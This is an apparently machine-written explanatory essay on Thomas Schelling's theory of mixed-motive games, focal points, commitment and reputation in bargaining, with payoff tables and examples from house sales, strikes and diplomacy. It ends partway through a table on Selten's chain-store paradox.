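# Thomas Schelling on commitment, threats and deterrence in mixed-motive games

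## Recognising a mixed-motive game

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who studied how people, firms and governments bargain when they can hurt one another but would rather avoid it. He shared the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with Robert Aumann for using game theory to explain conflict and cooperation. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) applied it to strikes, price wars, nuclear deterrence and managing one's own children. He argued that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, in which the parties want different things but all want to avoid certain outcomes.

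In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir of 1993, Schelling traced the theory to graduate school. He was reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding treatise on game theory when he realised that a bargainer can gain by limiting his own options. He then joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe, and spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. He published "An Essay on Bargaining" in 1956, after moving to Yale, and it became the second chapter of the 1960 book.

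Players first need to know which kind of game they are in, because limiting one's own options is decisive in some games but pointless in others.

### Payoff tables and reasoning backwards

Game theorists write a two-player game as a table. Each cell is an outcome, and its two numbers are payoffs, which measure how much the players, Row and Column, value that outcome. Row's payoff comes first. The table below shows a game that Schelling used, with the choices renamed.

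| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Top–Left is an equilibrium because switching alone would reduce Row's payoff from 2 to 0, or Column's from 5 to 0. Bottom–Right is also an equilibrium, since Row would fall from 5 to 1 and Column from 2 to 1. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting differently, and the prediction would fail. This argument rules out predictions that are not equilibria, but it doesn't settle whether to predict Top–Left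 or Bottom–Right, and Row and Column disagree about which is better.

The order of play can determine the outcome. If one player moves first and the other sees the move, the first mover gets 5. Suppose Column moves first. Row would answer Left with Top (2 against 0) and Right with Bottom (5 against 1). Column can work this out, so Column plays Left to get 5 rather than 2, and the result is (2, 5). If Row moves first, the same reasoning gives (5, 2), because Column would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right.

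### Three kinds of game

Schelling classified games by plotting each outcome as a point, with Row's payoff on one axis and Column's on the other. If all the points lie on a downward-sloping line, whatever one player gains the other loses, and the game is zero-sum, or one of pure conflict. If they all lie on an upward-sloping line, the players rank the outcomes identically and their only difficulty is coordinating their actions, so the game is one of pure coordination. Every other game is a mixed-motive game, in which the players disagree about how to rank at least one pair of outcomes and agree about at least one other pair. In the table above, they disagree about (2, 5) and (5, 2), but agree that both are better than (1, 0).

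He added in a footnote that the line has to be straight if the players can use chance. Take three outcomes worth (10, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 10). The players rank them in exactly opposite order, but both would prefer a coin toss between the two extremes, worth 5 on average to each, to the middle outcome. A bribe, or a threat of damage from outside the game, can also add a point off the line and give the players something to bargain about.

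In Schelling's best example, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains and unable to communicate. Each must decide whether to get off at the next station or stay on. Schelling described three sets of prizes without giving numbers, so the payoffs below (Holmes, Moriarty) are illustrative.

| Version | Both get off | Both stay on | They separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit (zero-sum) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
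| Rendezvous (pure coordination) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Disputed rendezvous (mixed-motive) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, each man has to guess what the other is guessing about him, but the games differ in what he wants the other to guess. In the pursuit, Holmes wants Moriarty to guess wrong. In the plain rendezvous, he wants Moriarty to guess right and doesn't care what the guess is. In the disputed rendezvous, he wants Moriarty to be sure, correctly, that Holmes is getting off.

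"Mixed-motive" covers more than "positive-sum", the everyday term for situations with a gain to share. Suppose two states at war can settle on terms worth (−10, −30) or (−30, −10), or let the war grow to (−100, −100). Both lose in every outcome, but the game is still mixed-motive because both prefer either settlement to the larger war. Schelling thought that only a war of complete extermination would be pure conflict. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev gives an example from the Korean War in his lecture notes *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005). Without negotiating, the Americans refrained from bombing supply bases in China, and the North Koreans refrained from bombing the harbours that supplied the Americans. Each side was trying to defeat the other, but both stood to lose from a wider war.

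The common interest need not come from shared values or goodwill. In Schelling's sense, two enemies have a common interest if they are in the same boat and would drown together, even if one of them arranged for them to be there. A player wins by doing well on its own scale of values, whether or not it does better than the opponent, so a union's most successful strike may be one it never has to call.

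None of this was obvious in 1960. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, once a leading Marxist economist and later a British defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies can have common interests, but he had assumed that the conflict and the common interests could be dealt with separately. Schelling's book had persuaded him that they could be parts of a single structure.

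### Why advice for zero-sum games fails

Much common-sense advice about conflict, such as keeping your plans secret and your options open, is advice for the pursuit version. Both pieces of advice are sound in a zero-sum game, and the second has a short proof. Let *S* be the set of Row's strategies (random mixtures included), *T* the set of Column's, and *u*(*s*, *t*) Row's payoff.

1. The most Row can guarantee is *v*(*S*) = max over *s* in *S* of [min over *t* in *T* of *u*(*s*, *t*)].
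2. If Row strikes out strategies and keeps only a subset *S*′, then *v*(*S*′) ≤ *v*(*S*), since the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole.

These lines hold in any game, but the guarantee is also a ceiling only in a zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Column can hold Row down to *v*(*S*), and Column wants to because Row's loss is Column's gain. A player who gives up options in a zero-sum game therefore cannot gain and may lose. In a mixed-motive game, Column pursues its own payoff and may have no reason to hold Row down to the guarantee. If Row could no longer play Top in the first table, Row's guarantee would drop from 5/3 to 0, but Column, moving first, would now play Right and Row would get 5.

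The value of secrecy also distinguishes the two games. In the pursuit, Holmes can toss a coin to decide and average 0 whatever Moriarty does, even if Moriarty knows about the toss. But if Moriarty learns the result before choosing, Holmes gets −1 for certain. Schelling cites von Neumann and Morgenstern as putting the danger of being found out at the centre of their theory. Moving first in the open can never help in such a game. In the disputed rendezvous, Holmes gets 2 if Moriarty is certain that Holmes is getting off, so Holmes would be foolish to hide his choice.

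Ignorance can be an advantage in a mixed-motive game. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists have to find each other using a map, and both dislike walking. He gave some respondents a version in which A knows where B has landed, B does not know where A is, and both know this. Most respondents playing B stayed where they were, and nearly all those playing A accepted that they would have to walk the whole way.

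Only part of the zero-sum advice should be reversed in a mixed-motive game. A player often wants to be predictable about what he will do but secretive about what he would accept. A house buyer, for example, gains if the seller correctly predicts that he won't go above a certain price, but loses if the seller learns that he would be willing to pay more.

### Why a bargain needs a focal point

Two people can have $100 if they agree how to divide it, and nothing if they don't. The bargaining range, the set of agreements that both prefer to none, includes every division that gives each of them something. Suppose they are considering 60–40. The one getting $60 would have settled for $50, the one getting $40 would have settled for $30, and each knows this about the other. The same reasoning applies to any other division, and Schelling concluded that "There is no resting place." If the two must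 write down their claims separately, every pair of claims that adds up to $100 is a Nash equilibrium, because a person who claimed more would lose the deal and one who claimed less would get less money.

People do reach agreements, however, and to explain how, Schelling starts with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each tries to pick the place that the other will expect them both to think of. He called such a place a focal point, meaning an outcome that stands out, for whatever reason, so that each party expects the other to expect it. To see whether people can find focal points without talking, he asked what he described as an unscientific sample a series of questions. Respondents succeeded if their answers matched.

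| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Tick a square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | An absolute majority chose Grand Central Station |
| Choose a time for that meeting | Nearly all chose noon |
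| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name any amount of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into piles A and B | 36 of 41 divided it equally |
| Back a winner, after a first ballot led 29 to 28 | 20 of 22 backed the leader |

These rates are far above chance. Two people ticking squares at random would match one time in sixteen, whereas a random pair of Schelling's respondents would both have ticked the upper left corner about one time in three. Some answers plainly depend on location. Schelling collected them in New Haven, Connecticut, and suggested that this may explain why respondents chose Grand Central Station. This is consistent with the theory, since a focal point depends on who the people are and what they know about each other.

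The harder test is a game in which the focal point favours one side. Schelling asked pairs to name heads or tails when two heads would pay A $3 and B $2, two tails the reverse, and a mismatch nothing. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 people playing A and 15 of the 22 playing B, so most of those in the worse position went along with it. Schelling judged that they did substantially better than chance, but if each A met each B, they would match only 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random choice. Almost all the gain would go to A, who would average $1.66, while B would average $1.25, the same as from random choice.

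Other versions gave clearer results. When two people had to claim shares of $100 without talking, 36 of 40 claimed $50. When two commanders had to draw a boundary on a map without clashing, most drew it along the river, and among those who ignored the river, only one of 56 possible pairings matched. In a third puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax. Most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, an equal split became the most common answer in both income groups.

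The case for focal points is weaker when the parties can talk, as they can in most real bargaining, because it then rests on analogy and anecdote. Schelling noted that people often split the difference or copy an earlier settlement, and that long negotiations over complicated formulas tend to end in something crude. Contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, ended at a flat 1 per cent of gross national product, though he conceded that the United States also wanted this. Similarly, an equal split may prevail because it seems fair or because the parties are equally strong. Schelling replied that people also arrive at an equal split when they cannot talk at all, so its conspicuousness must be part of the reason.

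Schelling also plausibly explained how focal points work when people can talk. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if they retreat to 49 they have no reason to stop there, and the other side will wait for more. Much of the skill in bargaining may therefore lie in framing the question early, so that the conspicuous answer is also a favourable one.

### What game theorists took from Schelling

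Game theorists of the 1950s mostly studied what coalitions of players could secure if all their agreements were binding. Myerson argues that Schelling did much to turn them towards games in which players cannot take agreements for granted. He supports this with three citations. John Harsanyi, responding to Schelling's criticism, promised in a 1961 footnote to extend his theory of bargaining to such games. Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that the existing approach had assumed away Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises. In their joint book of 1988, Harsanyi and Selten credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments. Myerson wrote his essay for a conference in Schelling's honour, so one might discount it a little, but the citations are specific. Schelling was more modest about his influence.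 In his 1980 preface he thought he had been mistaken to hope that game theory would turn towards practical problems, since most game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier.

Selten contributed a test for threats and promises called subgame perfection. A plan passes if carrying it out would be the player's best choice at every point the game could reach, including points the plan is meant to prevent. In the first table, with Column moving first, Row might announce that he will play Bottom whatever happens. If Column believes this, Column's best move is Right (2 against 1), and Row gets 5. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if Column plays Left anyway, Row gets 2 from Top and 0 from Bottom, so he has no reason to do what he announced. The plan fails the test, and working back from the last move leaves (2, 5) as the only outcome. Slantchev sees the same difficulty in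 the Cold War threat to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which the United States gained from making but would have had no incentive to carry out.

Some threats are credible. Myerson takes a two-round game whose first round is a prisoner's dilemma. Two friendly players get 30 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a player who is aggressive towards a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing. If the second round is the same game, no promise to reward good behaviour is credible, because aggression always gives a higher payoff in the last round. The result changes if the second round is a game in which two friendly players get 50 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 40 while the friendly player gets nothing. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria of that round, so the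 players can credibly threaten to switch from friendliness to aggression if someone cheats in the first round. A cheater would gain 20 in the first round and lose 30 in the second, so cheating is worthwhile only for a player who values next-round payoffs at less than two-thirds of present ones.

The threat works here only because the later game has more than one equilibrium and the players share an understanding of which one follows cheating. That shared understanding brings back focal points, on which the theorists disagreed. Harsanyi wanted rational play to depend only on the payoffs, and in the 1988 book he and Selten tried to use them to single out one equilibrium for every game. According to Myerson, Schelling had objected that any theorist's rule for choosing an equilibrium would confirm itself once everybody accepted it. If he was right, the rule would itself be a kind of focal point,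 and nobody could predict the outcome of a mixed-motive game from the payoffs without knowing what the players find conspicuous.

### A checklist

1. List the outcomes that could really happen, including breakdown, accident and escalation. Score each one for each side by that side's own values, and don't score it by who comes out ahead.
2. Look for two outcomes that both sides rank the same way. If there are none, and no gamble that both would prefer to some outcome, the game is zero-sum: hide your plans and keep your options.
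3. Look for two outcomes that the sides rank in opposite ways. If there are none, the game is pure coordination, and any signal that both can see will do.
4. If you find both kinds of pair, the game is mixed-motive, even if every outcome is a loss for everyone.
5. As a cross-check, ask whether you would be better off if the other side knew for certain what you were going to do. A yes rules out a zero-sum game.
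6. Find out who moves last and what they would want to do at that point, whatever they are announcing now.

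## Gaining in a bargain by binding yourself first

A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer's refusal to pay more is hard to believe, because even at $18,000 he would be $2,000 better off than with no house. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, based a solution on the fact that true claims are easier to prove than false ones. A buyer who really can't afford more can show the seller audited accounts. One who merely prefers not to pay more has no such proof, so he has to make his claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, but the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, and he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

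A bet lets the buyer bind himself without that loss. Suppose he signs an enforceable agreement with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Buys at $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Buys at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

With the bet in place, the buyer would rather lose the house than pay anything above $16,000. He shows the agreement to the seller, who can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit.

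The bet is a commitment, a visible and hard-to-reverse restriction of one's own later choice. The $5,000 is the penalty the buyer has arranged to suffer if he breaks it. Schelling called such an action a strategic move because it changes the other side's choice by changing what it expects one to do, though the seller can still refuse.

### How the seller can undo the bet

The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer now won't do, so the claim is currently worth nothing. The seller can offer the third party, say, $200 to cancel the bet, and add that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. If the third party accepts, every price up to $20,000 is possible again. A seller who then gets $18,000 is $1,800 better off, after paying the $200, than if he had sold at $16,000.

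Schelling traced the weakness to the fact that the forfeit would only move money from one person to another, so everyone concerned could agree to cancel it if they can negotiate together. The buyer is safer if the third party is hard to reach, or if he bets with many people at once, because finding and paying them all would use up time and money.

He also sketched a more elaborate version for two firms that can trade only with each other. Suppose the trade would earn them a combined profit of, say, $100,000. One firm takes slightly less than $100,000 in cash from an investor and promises in return to pay a $100,000 royalty if the trade goes ahead. That firm can now afford to trade only on terms that give it the whole profit, and the other firm has to accept those terms or forgo the trade. The third party is again the weak point, because the second firm could refuse to trade until the investor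 gives up part of the royalty. Schelling imagined specialist investors whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

The buyer also has to make sure the seller knows about the bet. If the seller doesn't know and holds out for $18,000, the buyer must walk away from a deal that would have earned him $2,000. And he has to commit before the seller does. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there who says "$16,000, cross my heart" wins, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If only some people hold this belief, and everybody knows who they are, the believers have the advantage because only they can bind themselves.

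Even a visible, early and irreversible bet can fail if the buyer underestimates the lowest price the seller would accept. If the house is worth $17,000 to the seller, both would gain from any price between $17,000 and $20,000, but the bet rules out all of those prices.

### The smallest penalty that works

Schelling worked out the same tactic for the previous section's game of Top, Bottom, Left and Right. In that game, Column moves first and plays Left, which leaves Row with 2 if he has not committed himself. Suppose that before Column moves, Row visibly arranges to lose 5 if he plays Top.

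| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | −3, 5 | −4, 0 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

1. If Column plays Left, Row prefers Bottom (0 against −3), and Column gets 1.
2. If Column plays Right, Row again prefers Bottom (5 against −4), and Column gets 2.
3. Column therefore plays Right, and Row gets 5.

Row has made two of his own payoffs worse and none of them better, and he ends up with 5 instead of 2.

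Row didn't need a penalty as large as 5. If Column plays Right, Row prefers Bottom whatever the penalty *p* is. If Column plays Left, Top gives Row 2 − *p* and Bottom gives him 0, so he prefers Bottom only if *p* is greater than 2. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect, because Row never incurs it.

A penalty below 2 is worse for Row than none. If it is 1, Column knows that Row would still answer Left with Top, so Column plays Left, and Row incurs the penalty and finishes with 1. Schelling made the same point about a similar game, saying that a player who sets too small a penalty simply imposes a loss on himself.

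The house sale is slightly different because the price can take any value. The most the buyer could gain by going over $16,000 is just under $4,000, so a forfeit of $4,000 is enough to keep him from doing so. A forfeit of $3,000 would still lower the most he would pay from $20,000 to $17,000, since at that point the price and the forfeit together would equal the $20,000 the house was worth to him.

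In the table's game, Row also has to consider that the commitment might fail. If Column plays Left anyway, out of spite or because he never noticed the penalty, Row gets 0 instead of 2. Row gains 3 if the commitment works and loses 2 if it doesn't, so the commitment is worth making as long as he thinks the chance of failure is below three in five. If Column has already played Left, the commitment comes too late and can only hurt Row.

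The two players may need penalties of different sizes to make their threats believable. In one of Schelling's larger games, Row needs a penalty of more than 3 and Column needs one of more than 4. If the only penalty they can arrange for themselves is 3.5, only Row can bind himself, which puts Column at a disadvantage.

Schelling also checked that ordinary game theory could accommodate this. He enlarged the table to include the decision to commit. Row can commit to Top, commit to Bottom or stay free, and has four ways of answering Column, which makes twelve strategies. Column chooses Left or Right for each of Row's three openings, which makes eight. Schelling then struck out every strategy that was never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. This left Row with two strategies, which were to stay free and pick the best reply, or to commit to Bottom. Column could then discard every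 plan that answers a commitment to Bottom with Left, because Left gives him 1 and Right gives him 2. Against Column's remaining plans, committing to Bottom always gives Row 5, while staying free sometimes gives him only 2.

Schelling found the exercise instructive, but warned that nobody could learn about commitments from tables of this kind alone, because they leave out timing, communication and the means of enforcement. The tables also become unmanageably large. Adding two rounds of possible commitments to a three-by-three game produces more than 10^100 columns.

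### Ways of binding oneself

As Schelling remarked, people and governments have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the practical questions are therefore about who can commit, by what means and how reliably. A bet or contract is the most direct method, but it is rarely absolutely binding. *Commitment Tactics* (1999), a chapter in a textbook on bargaining theory, starts from the more realistic case of partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke at some loss.

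The house buyer might be an agent with fixed instructions, representing a company whose directors have authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The agent can't agree to more, however persuasive the seller is. A messenger with a final offer is in the same position if the deadline will pass before he can get new instructions. The tactic fails if the seller can wait for the directors' next meeting or reach somebody with the power to change the instructions. The seller also has to believe that the limit exists, but every agent has a reason to understate his authority.

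**Agents with other incentives.** A player can also hand the decision to an agent who wants different things. In the next game, Column again moves first. The agent's payoffs are a by-product of the outcome, and each cell lists the payoffs to Row, the agent and Column, in that order.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 5 |

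If Row makes the second move himself, he will answer Left with Top and Right with Bottom. Column therefore plays Right and gets 5, and Row gets 1. If Row has irrevocably given the move to the agent, who always prefers Top, Column can expect 3 from Left and 2 from Right. Column therefore plays Left, and Row gets 5. Schelling added that even if Row had to pay the agent's 2 himself, he would keep 3, which is still more than 1.

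Column could play Right and bribe the agent with 1.5 to choose Bottom. The agent would get 1.5 instead of 1, and Column would get 3.5 instead of the 3 he gets from Left. Row therefore needs an agent whom Column can't pay, or one with a stronger preference for Top.

Motor insurance is a common example of this kind of delegation. A driver's threat to sue over a minor accident is not very convincing, but an insurance company is more likely to carry it out because it has to think of its reputation in later cases. Schelling also suggested, half seriously, that right of way on the road should go to the first driver who is visibly insured against everything, because no company would then insure the other. When unions pool their strike funds, each has less reason to avoid a strike. But delegation can weaken a bargainer if the agent's pay depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms, because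 the agent will then be too ready to concede.

Suppose a union wants $2 an hour and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials may tell the members that the company can easily pay $2, and even that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. If the members believe this, the officials can no longer settle for less without losing their jobs or control of the union. Management now faces a strike that the officials couldn't call off even if they wanted to. A government gets a similar advantage if the law limits what its negotiators may concede and the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change it.

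Schelling saw several difficulties with this tactic. The officials may not know how firmly they have bound themselves. The other side may be able to use the same tactic, though not necessarily to the same degree, since democracies and dictatorships differ in how far public opinion can bind them. The members may also come to insist on more than the other side can give. He also warned that an observer can seldom tell whether people are using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

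**Irreversible acts.** Schelling described commitment as a way of leaving the "last clear chance" to the other side. The term comes from accident law, which recognises that two people may both have been able to prevent a collision, but that one lost that ability earlier than the other. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop forces the other driver to give way. Congress can add an unwelcome provision to a bill at the end of its session, when the president has no time to ask for a better bill. An agency can spend its annual budget so early that the government has to give it more money, a tactic that the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency". Small forces stationed where they can't retreat serve a similar purpose.

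In 1957 striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains. They could rely on the drivers to brake. Schelling suggested that a driver could respond by setting the train moving slowly, climbing down where the strikers can see him and letting it roll towards them. The strikers would then have the last clear chance to avoid a collision. They could counter this tactic by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if the driver learns of it before he leaves the cab, because afterwards they can't move and nobody can stop the train.

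| Device | What holds the bargainer in place | Who can release him | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet or contract | A payment he would owe for giving way | The person he would owe | The other side buys that person off |
| Agent with fixed instructions | The agent's lack of authority | Whoever gave the instructions | The other side waits, or gets the instructions changed |
| Agent with other incentives | The agent's preference for standing firm | The agent | The other side bribes the agent, or the agent gains from any agreement |
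| Members, legislature or public | The rejection of a weaker deal at home | The members, legislators or voters | They demand more than the other side can give |
| Irreversible act | The lack of any way back | Nobody | The other side notices too late, or has also given up control |

### Does a tough legislature help a negotiator?

The "Schelling conjecture" is the idea that a negotiator gets better terms abroad if a legislature or some other group at home could reject the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, turned it into a general account of negotiations between governments. He described each leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with parties, officials and interest groups at home. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets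 overlap.

Suppose X and Y are dividing 100. X's legislature will accept any share of 30 or more, and Y's any share of 20 or more, so Y can get anything from 20 to 70. If Y now needs a larger majority and its minimum rises to 50, its share must fall between 50 and 70, which favours Y. If a requirement of unanimity raises the minimum to 80, they can't agree at all. Putnam therefore expected a small win-set to improve a country's share of any agreement while making agreement less likely.

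His examples show both effects, but they are weak evidence that constraints bring better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. Negotiators evidently believe such reminders work. But one British diplomat called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation", and the other side shouldn't be persuaded by a complaint that every negotiator makes.

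The drawbacks are easier to see. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each for domestic reasons. American trade negotiators once agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Foreign governments became warier of dealing with the United States, and in 1974 Congress tried to reassure them by guaranteeing a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements. The United States thus gave up part of a constraint that, according to the conjecture, should have helped it.

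Two studies of actual negotiations are more favourable. Koenig and Slapin (2004) examined the talks that produced the European Union's Treaty of Amsterdam. The member states that did best had a hawkish parliament and were moderately divided at home, while highly divided governments did badly. Domestic constraints may even have mattered more than the right to make the first proposal. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors, in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000), attributed the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power its negotiators gain from its unusual institutions. These findings fit the conjecture, but one study covers a single treaty, and the other compares two powers that differ in many ways besides their institutions.

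Theoretical work has narrowed the conjecture. Earlier models usually constrained only one side, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, analysed the case in which both are constrained. If one side is under a high constraint and the other under a low or medium one, the first does better than if neither were constrained, and the second does worse. But if the sides lack full information, the outcome can be the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. This is consistent with Schelling's insistence that the other side must be able to see the commitment.

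Elections can also reduce the benefit. In the model in *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a hawkish leader's threat to walk away is more believable than a dove's, which gives the hawk more power to renegotiate an agreement after an election. If voters judge candidates by what they are likely to do next, this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse deals than doves would.

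Division at home can leave a negotiator less constrained than unity would. Suppose that 45 per cent of legislators would accept only deal A, 45 per cent would accept only deal B, and 10 per cent would accept either. Both deals would pass with 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent would accept only A, only A could pass. The divided country could ratify more deals, so it has the larger win-set. Putnam thought this kind of division had made the 1978 Bonn summit succeed. Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States to free its oil prices, and each policy already had powerful supporters at home who had been unable to get it through. In a related formal model, Macartan Humphreys found that negotiators gain when their own side is divided on the issues the negotiators dispute and united on the issues the negotiators agree on.

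This work as a whole moderately supports a limited version of the conjecture. A constraint is most likely to help if the other side knows about it, is less constrained, and can still offer something the legislature would accept.

### When the other side refuses out of anger

Schelling noted that the buyer in the house sale wins unless the seller is so enraged that he keeps the house out of spite. Economists have studied such refusals with an experiment called the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money provided by the experimenter. If the other accepts, they each get the proposed share. If the other rejects, neither gets anything. The proposer is in much the same position as the committed buyer. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, and proposers would keep nearly everything. In practice, responders often reject small shares,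 even in a single round with a stranger, where they can't hope to win better offers later. Proposers commonly offer much more than the minimum.

Schelling's exception is therefore too common to ignore. How much it matters in the house example depends on what the house is worth to the seller, which Schelling didn't specify. If it is worth $12,000, a price of $16,000 divides the gain equally, and the seller has little to be angry about. If it is worth $15,900, the seller gains $100 and the buyer $4,000. The seller may well resent this, and refusing to sell out of spite would cost him only $100.

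The buyer should then weigh the risk of refusal when choosing his limit. Suppose the house is worth $12,000 to the seller, and the buyer would expect to pay $18,000 if he made no commitment. Binding himself to $13,000 would gain him $7,000 if the seller accepted, but with a one-in-two chance of refusal, his average gain would be $3,500. With a limit of $16,000 and a one-in-ten chance of refusal, it would be $3,600. The probabilities are invented, but they show how committing to a lower price can reduce the buyer's average gain.

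The laboratory game differs from the house sale in ways that could make refusals either more or less likely. The seller might be angrier than a responder, because the buyer contrived his own advantage, while the experimenter gives the proposer his. But a buyer whose directors set the limit can blame them. A seller who turns down an offer can usually look for another buyer, while a responder who refuses gets nothing.

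A bargainer's temperament can also protect him if the other side knows about it. Schelling pointed out that a player whose payoffs already have the pattern a commitment would create wins without making the commitment. A seller who would find accepting $16,000 so humiliating that he would rather keep the house doesn't need to make a bet, as long as the buyer learns this before making his own bet.

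## Staking a reputation on a position

The house buyer in the previous section needed a third party to take his bet and a court to enforce it. Rival governments have no such court, and many private bargainers can't find anyone to bet with. Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can commit himself without a bet or a court by arranging things so that giving way would damage his reputation and hurt him in later bargains. Schelling called this a potent means of commitment and "sometimes the only means".

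Suppose a union has demanded $2 an hour. A strike would cost its members $50,000, while accepting the employer's lower offer would cost them $30,000 in wages. If the union deals only with this employer, it should accept. But if it also deals with other employers, each might respond to a concession by offering less. Suppose each of those lower offers would cost the members $10,000. With one other employer, conceding costs $40,000, which is still cheaper than striking. With three, it costs $60,000, and the threat to strike is credible. Like the forfeit in the buyer's bet, the damage to the union's reputation has to cost more than the $20,000 the union would otherwise save by conceding.

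### What makes a reputation binding

An employer with a single plant and a single union can't copy this tactic, because he has no other negotiations that a concession would harm. The side that can point to more such negotiations has the advantage. Schelling saw the same tactic in the universal excuse "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else."

The tactic also requires that the people in those other negotiations learn both the original demand and the final settlement. A party with no public of its own may therefore try to keep the other side's public out of the talks. If both sides have a public and both fear a deadlock, they may agree to negotiate in secret.

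Even a fully public settlement may be hard to compare with the demand. If the union asks for $2 and gets $1.85 plus a package of benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage, outsiders can't tell how far it retreated. The union can then back down with less damage to its reputation, but an employer who foresees this has less reason to believe the demand. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It hadn't set the basic amounts and would have to use judgement to set them, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Schelling thought this made the announcement implausible.

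Outsiders can more easily check whether a negotiator has kept to a principle than to a number. A union would struggle to convince anyone that it could never accept less than $2.07½, but it can commit itself to profit sharing, or to a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce $2.07½. A government that has always refused to recognise regimes imposed by force can attach its present demand to that principle. Giving way would then risk discrediting the principle, so the other side may believe that the government would prefer a deadlock.

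### The opponent as the audience

A bargainer who will face the same opponent again can stake his reputation with that opponent, so he doesn't need an outside audience. He can say, in effect, "If I give way now, you will expect me to give way next time." Schelling used this to explain how a country can credibly threaten to resist a minor local attack. The territory may not be worth a fight, but resisting makes the country's later threats more believable.

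The opponent can't release the bargainer from such a pledge the way the third party can cancel the bet, for a reason Schelling gave in a footnote. The opponent may promise to think no worse of the bargainer for backing down, but he can't convincingly promise to ignore what he has just seen. If the threat fails to deter, both sides may want to separate it from the bargainer's reputation and find no way to do so.

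When the parties have no later dealings, they can sometimes create them by dividing the present issue into smaller ones. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt both governments. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe. The first few cuts show the recipient that the donor will make the rest, which gives the donor an obvious reason to make those early cuts.

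### The chain-store paradox

Schelling's argument seems to apply whenever a threatener faces a series of challenges. Reinhard Selten found that, in theory, it fails if everyone knows how long the series will be. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, recounts the example Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor must decide whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and everyone sees what has happened so far. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war.

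| What happens in a town | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The competitor enters and the store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
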